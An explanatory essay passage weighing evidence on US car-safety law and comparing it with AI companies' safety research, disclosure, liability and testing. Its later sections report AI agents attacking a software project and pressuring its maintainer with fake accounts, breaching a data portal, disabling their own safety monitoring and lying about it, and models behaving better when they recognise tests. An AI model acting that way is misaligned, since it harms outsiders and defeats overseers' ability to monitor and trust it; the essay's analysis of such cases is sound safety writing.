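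The percentages come from NHTSA's evaluations of individual devices. Most compare cars built just before and just after a model got the device, and use control groups to allow for other differences. This is good evidence, because cars of the same model built a year apart mostly have the same kinds of driver and use the same roads. NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, but it published disappointing results too. It found that antilock brakes, the most expensive safety feature linked to the standards, prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths. Kahane left such devices out of the count.

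A bigger weakness is the assumption that nothing else would have changed. In Kahane's model, occupant deaths without the devices rise to about 61,000 in 2005, nearly twice the actual number. Kahane concedes that the public might have responded by demanding stricter licensing or lower speed limits, or by driving less on weekend nights. Some of the 613,501 people counted as saved would therefore probably have lived anyway.

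### Why another estimate is 3.5 million

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that Nader helped to found, estimates that half a century of car safety saved 3.5 million lives. It compares actual deaths with the number there would have been if the death rate per mile had stayed at its mid-1960s level. The estimate therefore includes lives saved by anything that lowered the death rate, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster ambulances and better surgery.

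According to Kahane's figures, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk by 56 percent, and all other changes together cut it by 57 percent. These reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, of the 1960 risk. The table applies them to the miles Americans drove in 2012.

| Vehicles and belt use | Roads, drivers and medicine | Occupant deaths in 2012 |
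|---|---|---|
| As in 1960 | As in 1960 | 113,000 |
| As in 1960 | As in 2012 | 49,000 |
| As in 2012 | As in 1960 | 50,000 |
| As in 2012 | As in 2012 | 21,700 |

A comparison like the Center's, between the first row and the last, gives a difference of about 91,000 lives in one year. Kahane's, between the second row and the last, gives about 27,500. Starting from the first row and changing only the vehicles gives 63,000. Kahane's figure best estimates how many more people would die today in cars with 1960 technology, but it does not count people saved by safer cars whom better roads or medicine would now save anyway.

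The gap between the two totals is even wider than for 2012, because safer cars contributed little to the early fall in the death rate. By 1975, safety devices had reduced the average risk by less than 10 percent, partly because many cars built before the federal standards were still on the road. Kahane attributes the steep fall between 1965 and 1975 mainly to baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years, the completion of many Interstate highways, and the energy crisis, which brought a national speed limit of 55 mph. After 1983 the pattern reversed, and by 2012 safer vehicles and greater belt use had cut the remaining risk by about half, while all other changes together had cut it by about 16 percent.

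Most of the sharp fall in the ten years after the Safety Act passed therefore had other causes. The Center's figure is a fair measure of how much safer driving became, but not of what safer cars or the law achieved.

### How much was due to the law?

The devices save lives, but the law was not necessarily the reason carmakers fitted them. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the federal standards with all of the more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. A more careful study that it announced, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64 percent, to the standards and the rest to devices that carmakers fitted voluntarily.

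Kahane had attributed a much larger share to the standards in 2015, 547,938 of 613,501 lives, or 89 percent. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies define voluntary installation. The earlier study counted a device as voluntary if the carmaker fitted it before the rule took effect or if no rule ever required it. Once a rule was in force, the study attributed the device to the rule in every new car. The later study uses the share of new cars that had the device just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If that share was 30 percent, it treats 30 percent of installations as voluntary from then on, even after the rule covers every car.

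The newer method is better, but it still relies on a guess about what carmakers would have done without the law. That guess can give the law too much credit, as it does for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Carmakers fitted it to 17 percent of new light trucks in 2004 and 49 percent in 2007. In September 2006 NHTSA proposed requiring it, so the method assumes the voluntary share would have stayed at its 2007 level. But the share had nearly tripled in three years and would surely have kept rising for a while.

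The method can also understate the law's effect. President Johnson signed the Safety Act just after production of the 1967 models began, so the method counts the safety equipment on those cars as voluntary. But carmakers had installed much of it under pressure from Congress and to meet the government's rules for the cars it bought. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Safety ratings also led carmakers to change their cars when no law required it. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that vehicle improvements made in response to the insurance institute's crash tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They compared death rates in vehicles rated "good" with those in lower-rated vehicles. Their estimate was 52,937 before they adjusted for less frequent seat-belt use in the lower-rated vehicles. They did not adjust for drivers' age or sex, so part of the remaining difference in death rates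 may be due to who buys the better-rated cars. The institute was also judging its own programme. Even half the estimated number would show that carmakers respond to published test results.

### Belts and belt laws

Seat belts are the clearest case of a standard that was not enough by itself. Federal rules had required belts in new cars since 1968, but fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983. States then began to require people to wear them. Lives saved each year by all safety devices rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, by far the fastest growth in the period. These laws worked at once because the belts were already in the cars, whereas a new device takes years to spread as people replace their cars.

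Most of the 329,715 lives credited to belts therefore depended on both federal and state law. The federal standard put belts in cars, and state laws and publicity got people to wear them. Federal pressure also helped bring about the state laws, since NHTSA had offered in 1984 to drop its airbag rule if enough states passed them. This complicates both sides of the old argument over whether to change cars or drivers. Moynihan had thought it easier to change cars than people, but the belt, the most effective safety device in the car, worked only if people got into the habit of wearing it.

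### How much was due to research?

None of these studies estimates how many lives depended on crash research, but the table of devices gives a rough indication. Belts, door locks, steering columns and dashboards account for about 486,000 of the 613,501 lives saved, or 79 percent, and Cornell's researchers had identified all four as priorities by 1956. Airbags and side-impact protection, on which NHTSA did much of its own research, account for about 12 percent.

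This crude count suggests that most of the benefit came from applying knowledge that predated the law, and much less from the research the law funded. It exaggerates the difference, because later research also improved the older devices, and the newest ones had been in cars for only part of the period. It also doesn't show that carmakers would have done nothing without Cornell. Pilots wore belts long before anyone compiled crash statistics on them, and Volvo's own engineers developed its three-point belt.

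The case that research mattered is strongest for door locks, because only counting the injured could have disproved the belief that it was safer to be "thrown clear" of a crash. Research also helped win support for belts and the Act itself, but that effect can't be measured in lives saved.

### What the devices cost

According to Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, safety equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average 2019 car. That was about 9 percent of the car's cost. Carrying the extra weight used about $57 worth of fuel in the first year. (Simons and colleagues print $76, but the fuel-economy figures they give imply $57.)

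Over the 52 years to 2019, the equipment and its fuel cost about $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, compared with benefits of $17.3 trillion. Most of those benefits are the value placed on life and health themselves. Simons and colleagues value a death prevented in 2019 at $11.3 million, of which $9.7 million is for lost quality of life. The economic losses avoided, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, come to $3.7 trillion on their own, about three and a half times the cost.

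Simons and colleagues attribute $586 billion of the cost to the standards. Dividing this by 552,174 lives gives about $1.1 million per life, not counting the injuries that the same equipment prevented. The calculation also leaves out the cost of campaigns that persuaded people to wear seat belts, but only enormously expensive campaigns would have changed the result.

### The death rate was already falling

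Critics of the law point out that deaths per mile had fallen by about 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, with no federal standards at all. That is about 4.5 percent a year. The fall of 81 percent between 1960 and 2012 works out at only about 3 percent a year. (The later figure covers only people in vehicles, so the comparison is approximate.)

This is a serious objection to the 3.5 million figure, which assumes that without reform the death rate would have stopped falling in the mid-1960s. It hardly weakens Kahane's estimate, which does not use the long-run trend. Better roads and medicine cannot explain why drivers died less often in cars with the new steering column than in nearly identical cars built a year or two earlier.

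The earlier decline would also not necessarily have continued. The death rate had begun to rise again in the early 1960s, and some of the changes behind the decline, such as building the first limited-access highways and training the first generation of drivers, could happen only once.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel safer drive less carefully, and that this had cancelled out the benefit of the standards. He used data from before 1966 to predict death rates for the following years and found that the actual rates, up to 1972, were no lower than predicted. In his account, fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were.

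Kahane's method cannot rule this out, because it assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. But a complete offset would require a very large change in driving. If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45 percent, it would have to lead to 82 percent more crashes of the same severity to cancel its benefit to the wearer (1/0.55 = 1.82).

Peltzman also looked too early. Kahane estimated that safety devices prevented only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, and less in each year before that. A forecast based on twenty years of earlier data could easily miss an effect of that size, whether or not drivers were taking more risks.

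Belt laws provided a better test, because states passed them at different times. A 2003 study by the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared states and found that higher belt use reduced deaths. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people. But the reduction in deaths was smaller than NHTSA's estimates implied, possibly because the most reckless drivers are the last to buckle up. Some drivers may well take slightly more risk in a safer car, but the evidence is against Peltzman's claim that this cancels out the benefit.

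The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that people outside vehicles make up a growing share of those killed. Their share would rise even if their number stayed the same, because fewer people were dying inside vehicles, so the increase alone does not support Peltzman.

### Other countries did better

American road deaths fell by about 16 percent between 1979 and 2002. Over the same period, road deaths fell by nearly half in Britain and about half in Canada and Australia. Leonard Evans, a physicist who had worked on safety at GM, used this comparison to argue that the United States had focused too much on vehicles and too little on drivers.

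The comparison is somewhat unfair, because total deaths also depend on how much people drive, but Evans's main point is sound. The other countries also had seat belts and crashworthy cars, and the Australian state of Victoria made belt use compulsory in 1970, fourteen years before any American state did. Britain and Australia also enforced their drink-driving laws more strictly. Their record is therefore no evidence against safer cars. It shows that a country could get such cars without the American law, although foreign carmakers that sold in the United States had to meet American standards.

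Smart Cities Dive reports that nearly half of the vehicle occupants killed in US crashes in 2024, among those whose belt use was known, were not wearing a belt. NHTSA estimates that road crashes killed 36,640 people in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. In 1965, when Americans drove far less, crashes killed about 49,000. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles.

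## Do AI companies neglect safety research as carmakers did?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the leading AI companies do and publish a lot of safety research, unlike GM in the mid-1950s, but also control much of the evidence that outsiders would need to judge them. Writers on technology have drawn opposite lessons from the history of car safety, and this evidence doesn't fully support either. Some see AI companies repeating the carmakers' conduct and want regulation soon, while others think the American law is the mistake to avoid.

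### The case for regulating early

In *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), the programmer Greg Wilson argues that one industry after another has responded to safety concerns in the same way. Companies first deny the harm, then object that nobody knows enough to regulate yet, and then promise that the market will provide safety if customers want it. Once a rule is in force, they find that it costs less than they predicted. Wilson's other example is thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without more data. It injured perhaps 10,000 children in countries that had approved it. Wilson concludes that anyone who now trusts the market to deal with privacy, algorithms or online platforms should have to explain why this time is different.

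Wilson's argument about the market is sound, because buyers cannot judge a hazard they cannot see. That was true of car interiors in the 1950s and is surely true of AI models. But he treats the carmakers as a single group, although Ford and Chrysler paid for crash research that GM refused to support. He also states as fact that the Corvair was prone to rolling over, which the federal tests did not support. Two cases in which the regulators were right cannot show how often an industry's objections are wrong. In 1972, for example, the carmakers correctly objected that the government's test dummy was too loosely specified.

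### Arguments against copying the car law

Kenneth Whyte wrote his 2021 Quillette article as a warning to politicians about internet companies. He thinks Congress passed a punitive law when a quieter method was already working. Before the Safety Act, the government's purchasing rules had covered steering columns, door locks and dashboards, which account for about 157,000 of the lives saved in Kahane's count. Whyte would have built on those rules and added laws on seat belt use and drunk driving. Nader opposed compulsory belt use, telling a government hearing in 1983, "We learned that in prohibition".

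Whyte also blames the safety campaign for lasting damage to GM, whose shares fell 37 percent from their early 1966 peak to the end of the year. This is weak evidence, since the Dow Jones index also fell about 19 percent that year. His point about purchasing is stronger and applies directly to AI, because a government can refuse to buy systems that do not meet its safety conditions. Such purchasing conditions worked quickly for cars, though, because doctors and engineers had already agreed on which parts to change.

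In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that too much caution fills an "invisible graveyard" with people whom a delayed technology would have saved. In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create a federal framework for driverless cars, and safety advocates helped to defeat them. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. They want Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI.

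Delay does lead to deaths, as the slow spread of seat belts showed, but 278,000 is a misleading estimate of how many. If driverless cars had covered 1 percent of all miles in those years, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,200 people (278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). The argument is also weaker for AI in general. Anyone can check whether a driverless car is safer than human drivers, because their death rate is well measured, but there is no such baseline for an AI system that writes software or runs experiments.

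Arbel, who wants AI companies to have a "Volvo moment", argues that safety can come from inside an industry before any rule requires it. His other example is the American nuclear industry, which founded a body to spread professional safety norms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators wrote those norms down. Arbel would encourage AI companies with tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and public awards. He thinks this would also help later regulators, because AI does not yet have a safety measure comparable to the three-point seat belt. The history of cars supports him, since the first federal standards mostly copied what engineers had already worked out. His nuclear example is less encouraging, because those companies already had a federal regulator and acted only after a reactor had partly melted down.

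### What counts as spending on safety?

Computing power is the scarce resource in AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for research and development in one week of July 2026. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that research driven by AI itself took about 12 percent. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could measure the same things. Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs.

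The known figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 20% | Share of the compute it had secured that OpenAI promised to its safety team |
| 1–2% | Share that OpenAI's team received, according to Arbel |
| 6% | Safety work as a share of Anthropic's research and development compute, July 13–20, 2026 |
| About 20% extra | Added cost of OpenAI's new safety monitoring, August 2026 |

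The last figure comes from *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The total depends heavily on whether monitoring counts as safety research. For example, a company might use 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety, and then start monitoring all of that research, which takes another 20 units. If monitoring counts, the safety share rises from 6 percent to 22 percent (26 of 120 units), although nobody has done any more safety research. GM's totals of $1.25 million and $193 million differed for much the same reason.

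OpenAI's promise is more informative than the other figures because it lets us judge the company by its own standard. By Arbel's figures, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it had promised. Those figures cover only one team, so they do not show how much safety work the company did in total.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to distinguish safety work from capability research, which makes models more powerful, so that governments or companies can limit the latter. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around any limit. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but then companies couldn't shift compute to safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some narrow safety work, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than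 exempt capability research by mistake.

Arbel's tax credit would have the same problem, because a company could claim it for work it was going to do anyway, much as GM could count ordinary work on brakes as safety engineering. Arbel replies that companies already spend as much as they want on capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to divert a modest safety subsidy to capabilities. But a company could claim the credit for work it had already planned without diverting any money.

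Nobody knows the right share for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if developing AI at full speed carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on would cut the chance to 51 percent. A 25 percent chance would fall to 14 percent. In both cases, cutting capability research as well would lower the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger. Crash researchers could measure how much a padded dashboard reduced the force on a head, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI safety research as a whole.

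### What researchers publish

Academic interest in AI safety has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of papers accepted at the conferences it covered. In 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4 percent, slightly more than the number on AI ethics.

Companies publish a good share of AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for a larger share of company papers (255 of 1,272, or 20 percent) than of university papers (438 of 3,140, or 14 percent). But companies keep much of their capability research secret, so safety probably makes up a smaller share of all their research than of their published papers.

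Both studies also found neglected topics, as Frickel and colleagues' idea of undone science would predict. Company papers concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend. They contained little on what happens after a model is released, although the companies hold the best data on that. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety and ethics at the four machine-learning venues where most safety research appears.

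Some of the companies' safety research is ambitious. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The researchers could already measure these failures, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Even so, Anthropic applied its best new technology to safety, which GM never did for crash injury in the 1950s, and Anthropic published the result.

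### Who can see inside the companies?

Cornell's researchers could study crashes without the carmakers' permission, because the evidence was on public roads and in hospitals. GM's refusal to support their project, ACIR, cost it money but did not stop it. Researchers outside AI companies depend more on the companies they study. They can experiment with a released model, but only the company has its unreleased models and the records of how its own staff use them.

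METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside evaluator can see a company's evidence without being able to publish all of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

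OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outsiders closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI has set rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

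*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that people distrust some evaluators because of such close ties to the industry, and because these evaluators share investors and funders with other AI researchers. John Moore faced the same problem at ACIR, and took carmakers' money only if it came from more than one company. That works for money but not for access, since only OpenAI can let an evaluator examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

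Public funding at least removes the dependence on industry money. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. This was several times NHTSA's request for crashworthiness research in 2018, though it was not an annual budget. The institute has published results that embarrass companies. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that during a test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

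### Publishing bad results

Anthropic responded that month with its own assessment, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and in the company's own work. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Similar disclosures from carmakers before 1966 are hard to find.

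Voluntary disclosure still lets a company choose what to publish and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Safety Act addressed this problem for cars by making defect notices compulsory. A list of 19 cases also cannot show how often agents misbehave without a count of the tasks they performed and the incidents that went unnoticed.

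### Open talk of danger, and pressure to go fast

Unlike GM's leaders in the 1950s, AI companies discuss the dangers of their products in public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated research could help with safety, but that rapid self-improvement by AI is not necessarily something the company should pursue. The politics also differ. Crash-safety advocates had no lobby in the 1950s, but pro-safety groups had become a major source of campaign money by October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

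Critics reply that companies sound different when they talk to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus for its share offering. By his reading, Anthropic mainly plans to use AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. Ford gave in to a milder form of this commercial pressure when it dropped its safety campaign in 1956.

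Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, it slowed down to a limited extent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice some speed for safety, but if the forecasters are right, it gave the rest of the world very little extra time.

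Amodei had defended the company's record in October in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in compute deals, a draft bill that would override parts of state law, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei listed steps that had cost the company money, including its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its strict filters against biological misuse, and its delayed release of a powerful model. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

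One item on Calvin's list does resemble the carmakers' past behavior. After Claude hacked outsiders' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. The company looked for the cause outside its product, as Howard Gandelot of GM did with his theory about car doors. Anthropic later withdrew from that position.

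### The three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

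Both accounts could be partly true, since employees can break a confidentiality rule and their dismissal can still frighten their colleagues. The case is closer to that of the crash researchers who, by Nader's account, kept quiet because they needed the industry's cooperation than to GM's investigation of Nader, who was an outsider. The pressure to keep quiet is stronger on people who work for the companies they study, as many AI safety researchers do. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI published rules for outside assessors that cover their discussions with employees. Clear rules might prevent another such dispute, provided they leave employees free to report bad news.

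### Crashworthy code

Weak liability was one reason carmakers did so little about dangerous interiors, and software companies have similar protection. American tort law does not generally require developers to pay for economic losses caused by bad code (Musser 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*). Most US attempts to legislate general liability for software have failed, though ordinary tort law still applies, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

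*Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019) proposed borrowing a solution from the crashworthiness cases of the 1960s for software that controls physical things, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and medical devices. Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell describes three positions that Choi rejected. Some scholars would make companies pay for every accident their software causes, some would shield them from liability to protect innovation, and some would leave the matter to existing law.

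Choi objects to relying on existing law because courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care to prevent an error. Large programs are so complex that a company can test its code at great expense and still miss a mistake that would appal a jury. A court therefore can't tell from the error alone whether the company was careless.

He proposes that courts examine how the software behaved after something went wrong. He treats software errors as inevitable events whose harm the manufacturer must limit, just as the *Larsen* court treated collisions. Companies would have a duty to use known fault-tolerant designs, which keep a system reasonably safe when part of it fails.

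Suppose a robot lawn mower's software freezes and the machine runs over its owner's foot. The owner could argue that a separate circuit should have stopped the blade when the software froze, and would not have to prove that a careful programmer would have found the bug. If courts followed *Larsen* closely, the manufacturer would owe damages only for the injuries that this circuit would have prevented.

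The idea extends fairly naturally to AI agents. A company could be liable for giving an agent more access than its task required, or for having no quick way to stop it, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August 2026 would then be part of a legal duty as well as a voluntary expense. Choi has since argued for a negligence-based approach to AI that examines the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain it, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*

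But an AI agent, unlike a car, can interfere with its own safeguards. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's account of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied doing so. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that the agent could switch off was ever adequate. Courts also award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Gan models.

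## Can AI systems be tested for safety as cars are?

AI companies and outside evaluators run many safety evaluations, which test whether a system has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. Nobody can yet predict from the results how safe the system will be in use. Crash tests are better at predicting how safe a car will be on the road, though less so than their reputation suggests.

Four things make a crash test informative. Engineers understand the hazard, which is that a body has to lose a lot of energy in a short distance. Researchers have measured, at least roughly, how much load a body can bear. Laboratories can repeat the test. Records of real crashes show whether cars that do well in the test also protect people on the road.

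Testing AI for safety means testing for several kinds of hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Evaluators understand some of these fairly well. For example, a model that breaks into a realistic practice network can probably break into similar real networks. Evaluators know much less about what would lead a model to deceive its developers.

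AI evaluations also generally lack an equivalent of the data on human tolerance. A head-injury score of 700 can be translated into a risk of skull fracture, although estimates of that risk range from 5 to 31 percent. If a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 95 to 90 percent, nobody knows how many more people will come to harm. The number depends on who is asking, what they could have found elsewhere and what they do next.

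AI tests should be easier to repeat than crash tests. The *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012), from the insurers' institute IIHS, requires a frontal test speed within 1 km/h of 64.4 km/h, and every test destroys a car. An evaluator can put the same question to a model thousands of times for very little money. But a slightly different question may get a very different answer.

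### Passing at one speed

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with crash tests fails because no theory predicts how AI models behave as physics predicts how cars behave. If a car protects its occupants at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at any lower speed, because they know what determines the result. Results on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, don't support similar predictions about untested questions. A model may refuse one dangerous request and grant another that differs by a few characters, and nobody knows which features of the wording matter.

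To measure this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark, ten in each of 16 categories, and wrote each one in 20 ways without changing its meaning. They gave every version to 11 open models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 points depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

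A spread of 5 points is less striking than it looks. Suppose a model responded unpredictably to just 16 of the 160 requests, refusing half the time whatever the wording. Chance alone would then produce a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst of 20 runs. The 20-point spread is harder to dismiss, since even 160 coin tosses would typically give only about 15. The researchers' significance tests also suggest that wording had a real effect. In the median case, 11 of 45 pairs of wordings differed significantly, when chance would produce two or three. (In any case, a model that hands out a smuggling plan on a coin toss is not safe.)

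The models were small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and far behind the leading systems of late 2026. The experiment therefore cannot show how much wording affects those systems. It does suggest improving benchmarks by asking every question in many ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

The guarantee is also weaker for cars than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Airbags saved people in severe crashes but killed some in mild ones. By November 1996 NHTSA had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child, while airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 lives. A car could therefore do well in a 30 mph test and still be deadly at a lower speed. But engineers could work out that the inflating bag was hitting people who were too close to it. In 1997 the agency changed its test so that carmakers could fit gentler airbags.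 An evaluator who finds a failure in an AI model usually can't identify the cause, and so doesn't know where else to expect the failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A car's structure responds to hitting a wall in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them, but only because engineers deliberately wrote software to do this.

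The UK AI Security Institute found signs of this in October 2026, when it investigated Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. These results alone are not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from caution because the models thought they were being tested.

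Another result from the same investigation suggests that recognizing a test does not fully explain the model's attacks. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model may not have believed this, but there is no sign that it attacked only because it thought the target was fictional.

When a model can recognize that it is being tested, a pass is less informative than a failure. A model that attacks someone in a test has shown that it can behave that way, but one that behaves well may be doing so only because it noticed the test.

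### Carmakers also designed to the test

Crash tests have weaknesses of their own. NHTSA's rating programme normally crashes only one car of each model. To find out how much the results vary, the agency crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations, built consecutively on the same production line, at three laboratories (Machey and Gauthier, *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability*, 1984). Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined data from that study and found wide differences in the head-injury scores (*Highway Safety*, 1995).

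The auditors also compared NHTSA's star ratings with carmakers' own repeats of the same test. The rating changed by one star in 32 percent of cases and by two or more in 8 percent. Cars in the worst-scoring fifth had clearly higher death rates in real frontal crashes, but the other four-fifths did not differ significantly from one another. An AI benchmark could likewise be useful for identifying the least safe systems, even if small differences in score mean nothing.

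Carmakers also learned to design for particular tests. From 1995, IIHS ran a crash test in which 40 percent of a car's front end hit a barrier, and eventually nearly every model earned the top rating of "good". IIHS researchers then looked at frontal crashes that had seriously injured or killed people in cars rated good. Nearly a quarter involved only a small part of the front end, so the impact had largely missed the structure meant to absorb it.

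In August 2012 IIHS published the first results of its small-overlap frontal crash test, which uses 25 percent overlap. Only two of the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good rating (Cicchino 2012, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*). IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, said most carmakers designed their vehicles to "ace" the two existing frontal tests (Automotive Fleet, *Acura TL Volvo S60 draw top ratings in new IIHS frontal crash*). Volvo had run similar small-overlap tests since the late 1980s, and the structure of its S60 held up best.

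Other carmakers then strengthened their cars, but some did so only on the driver's side, which IIHS tested because every car has a driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. Two of the SUVs looked the same on both sides but did much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem.

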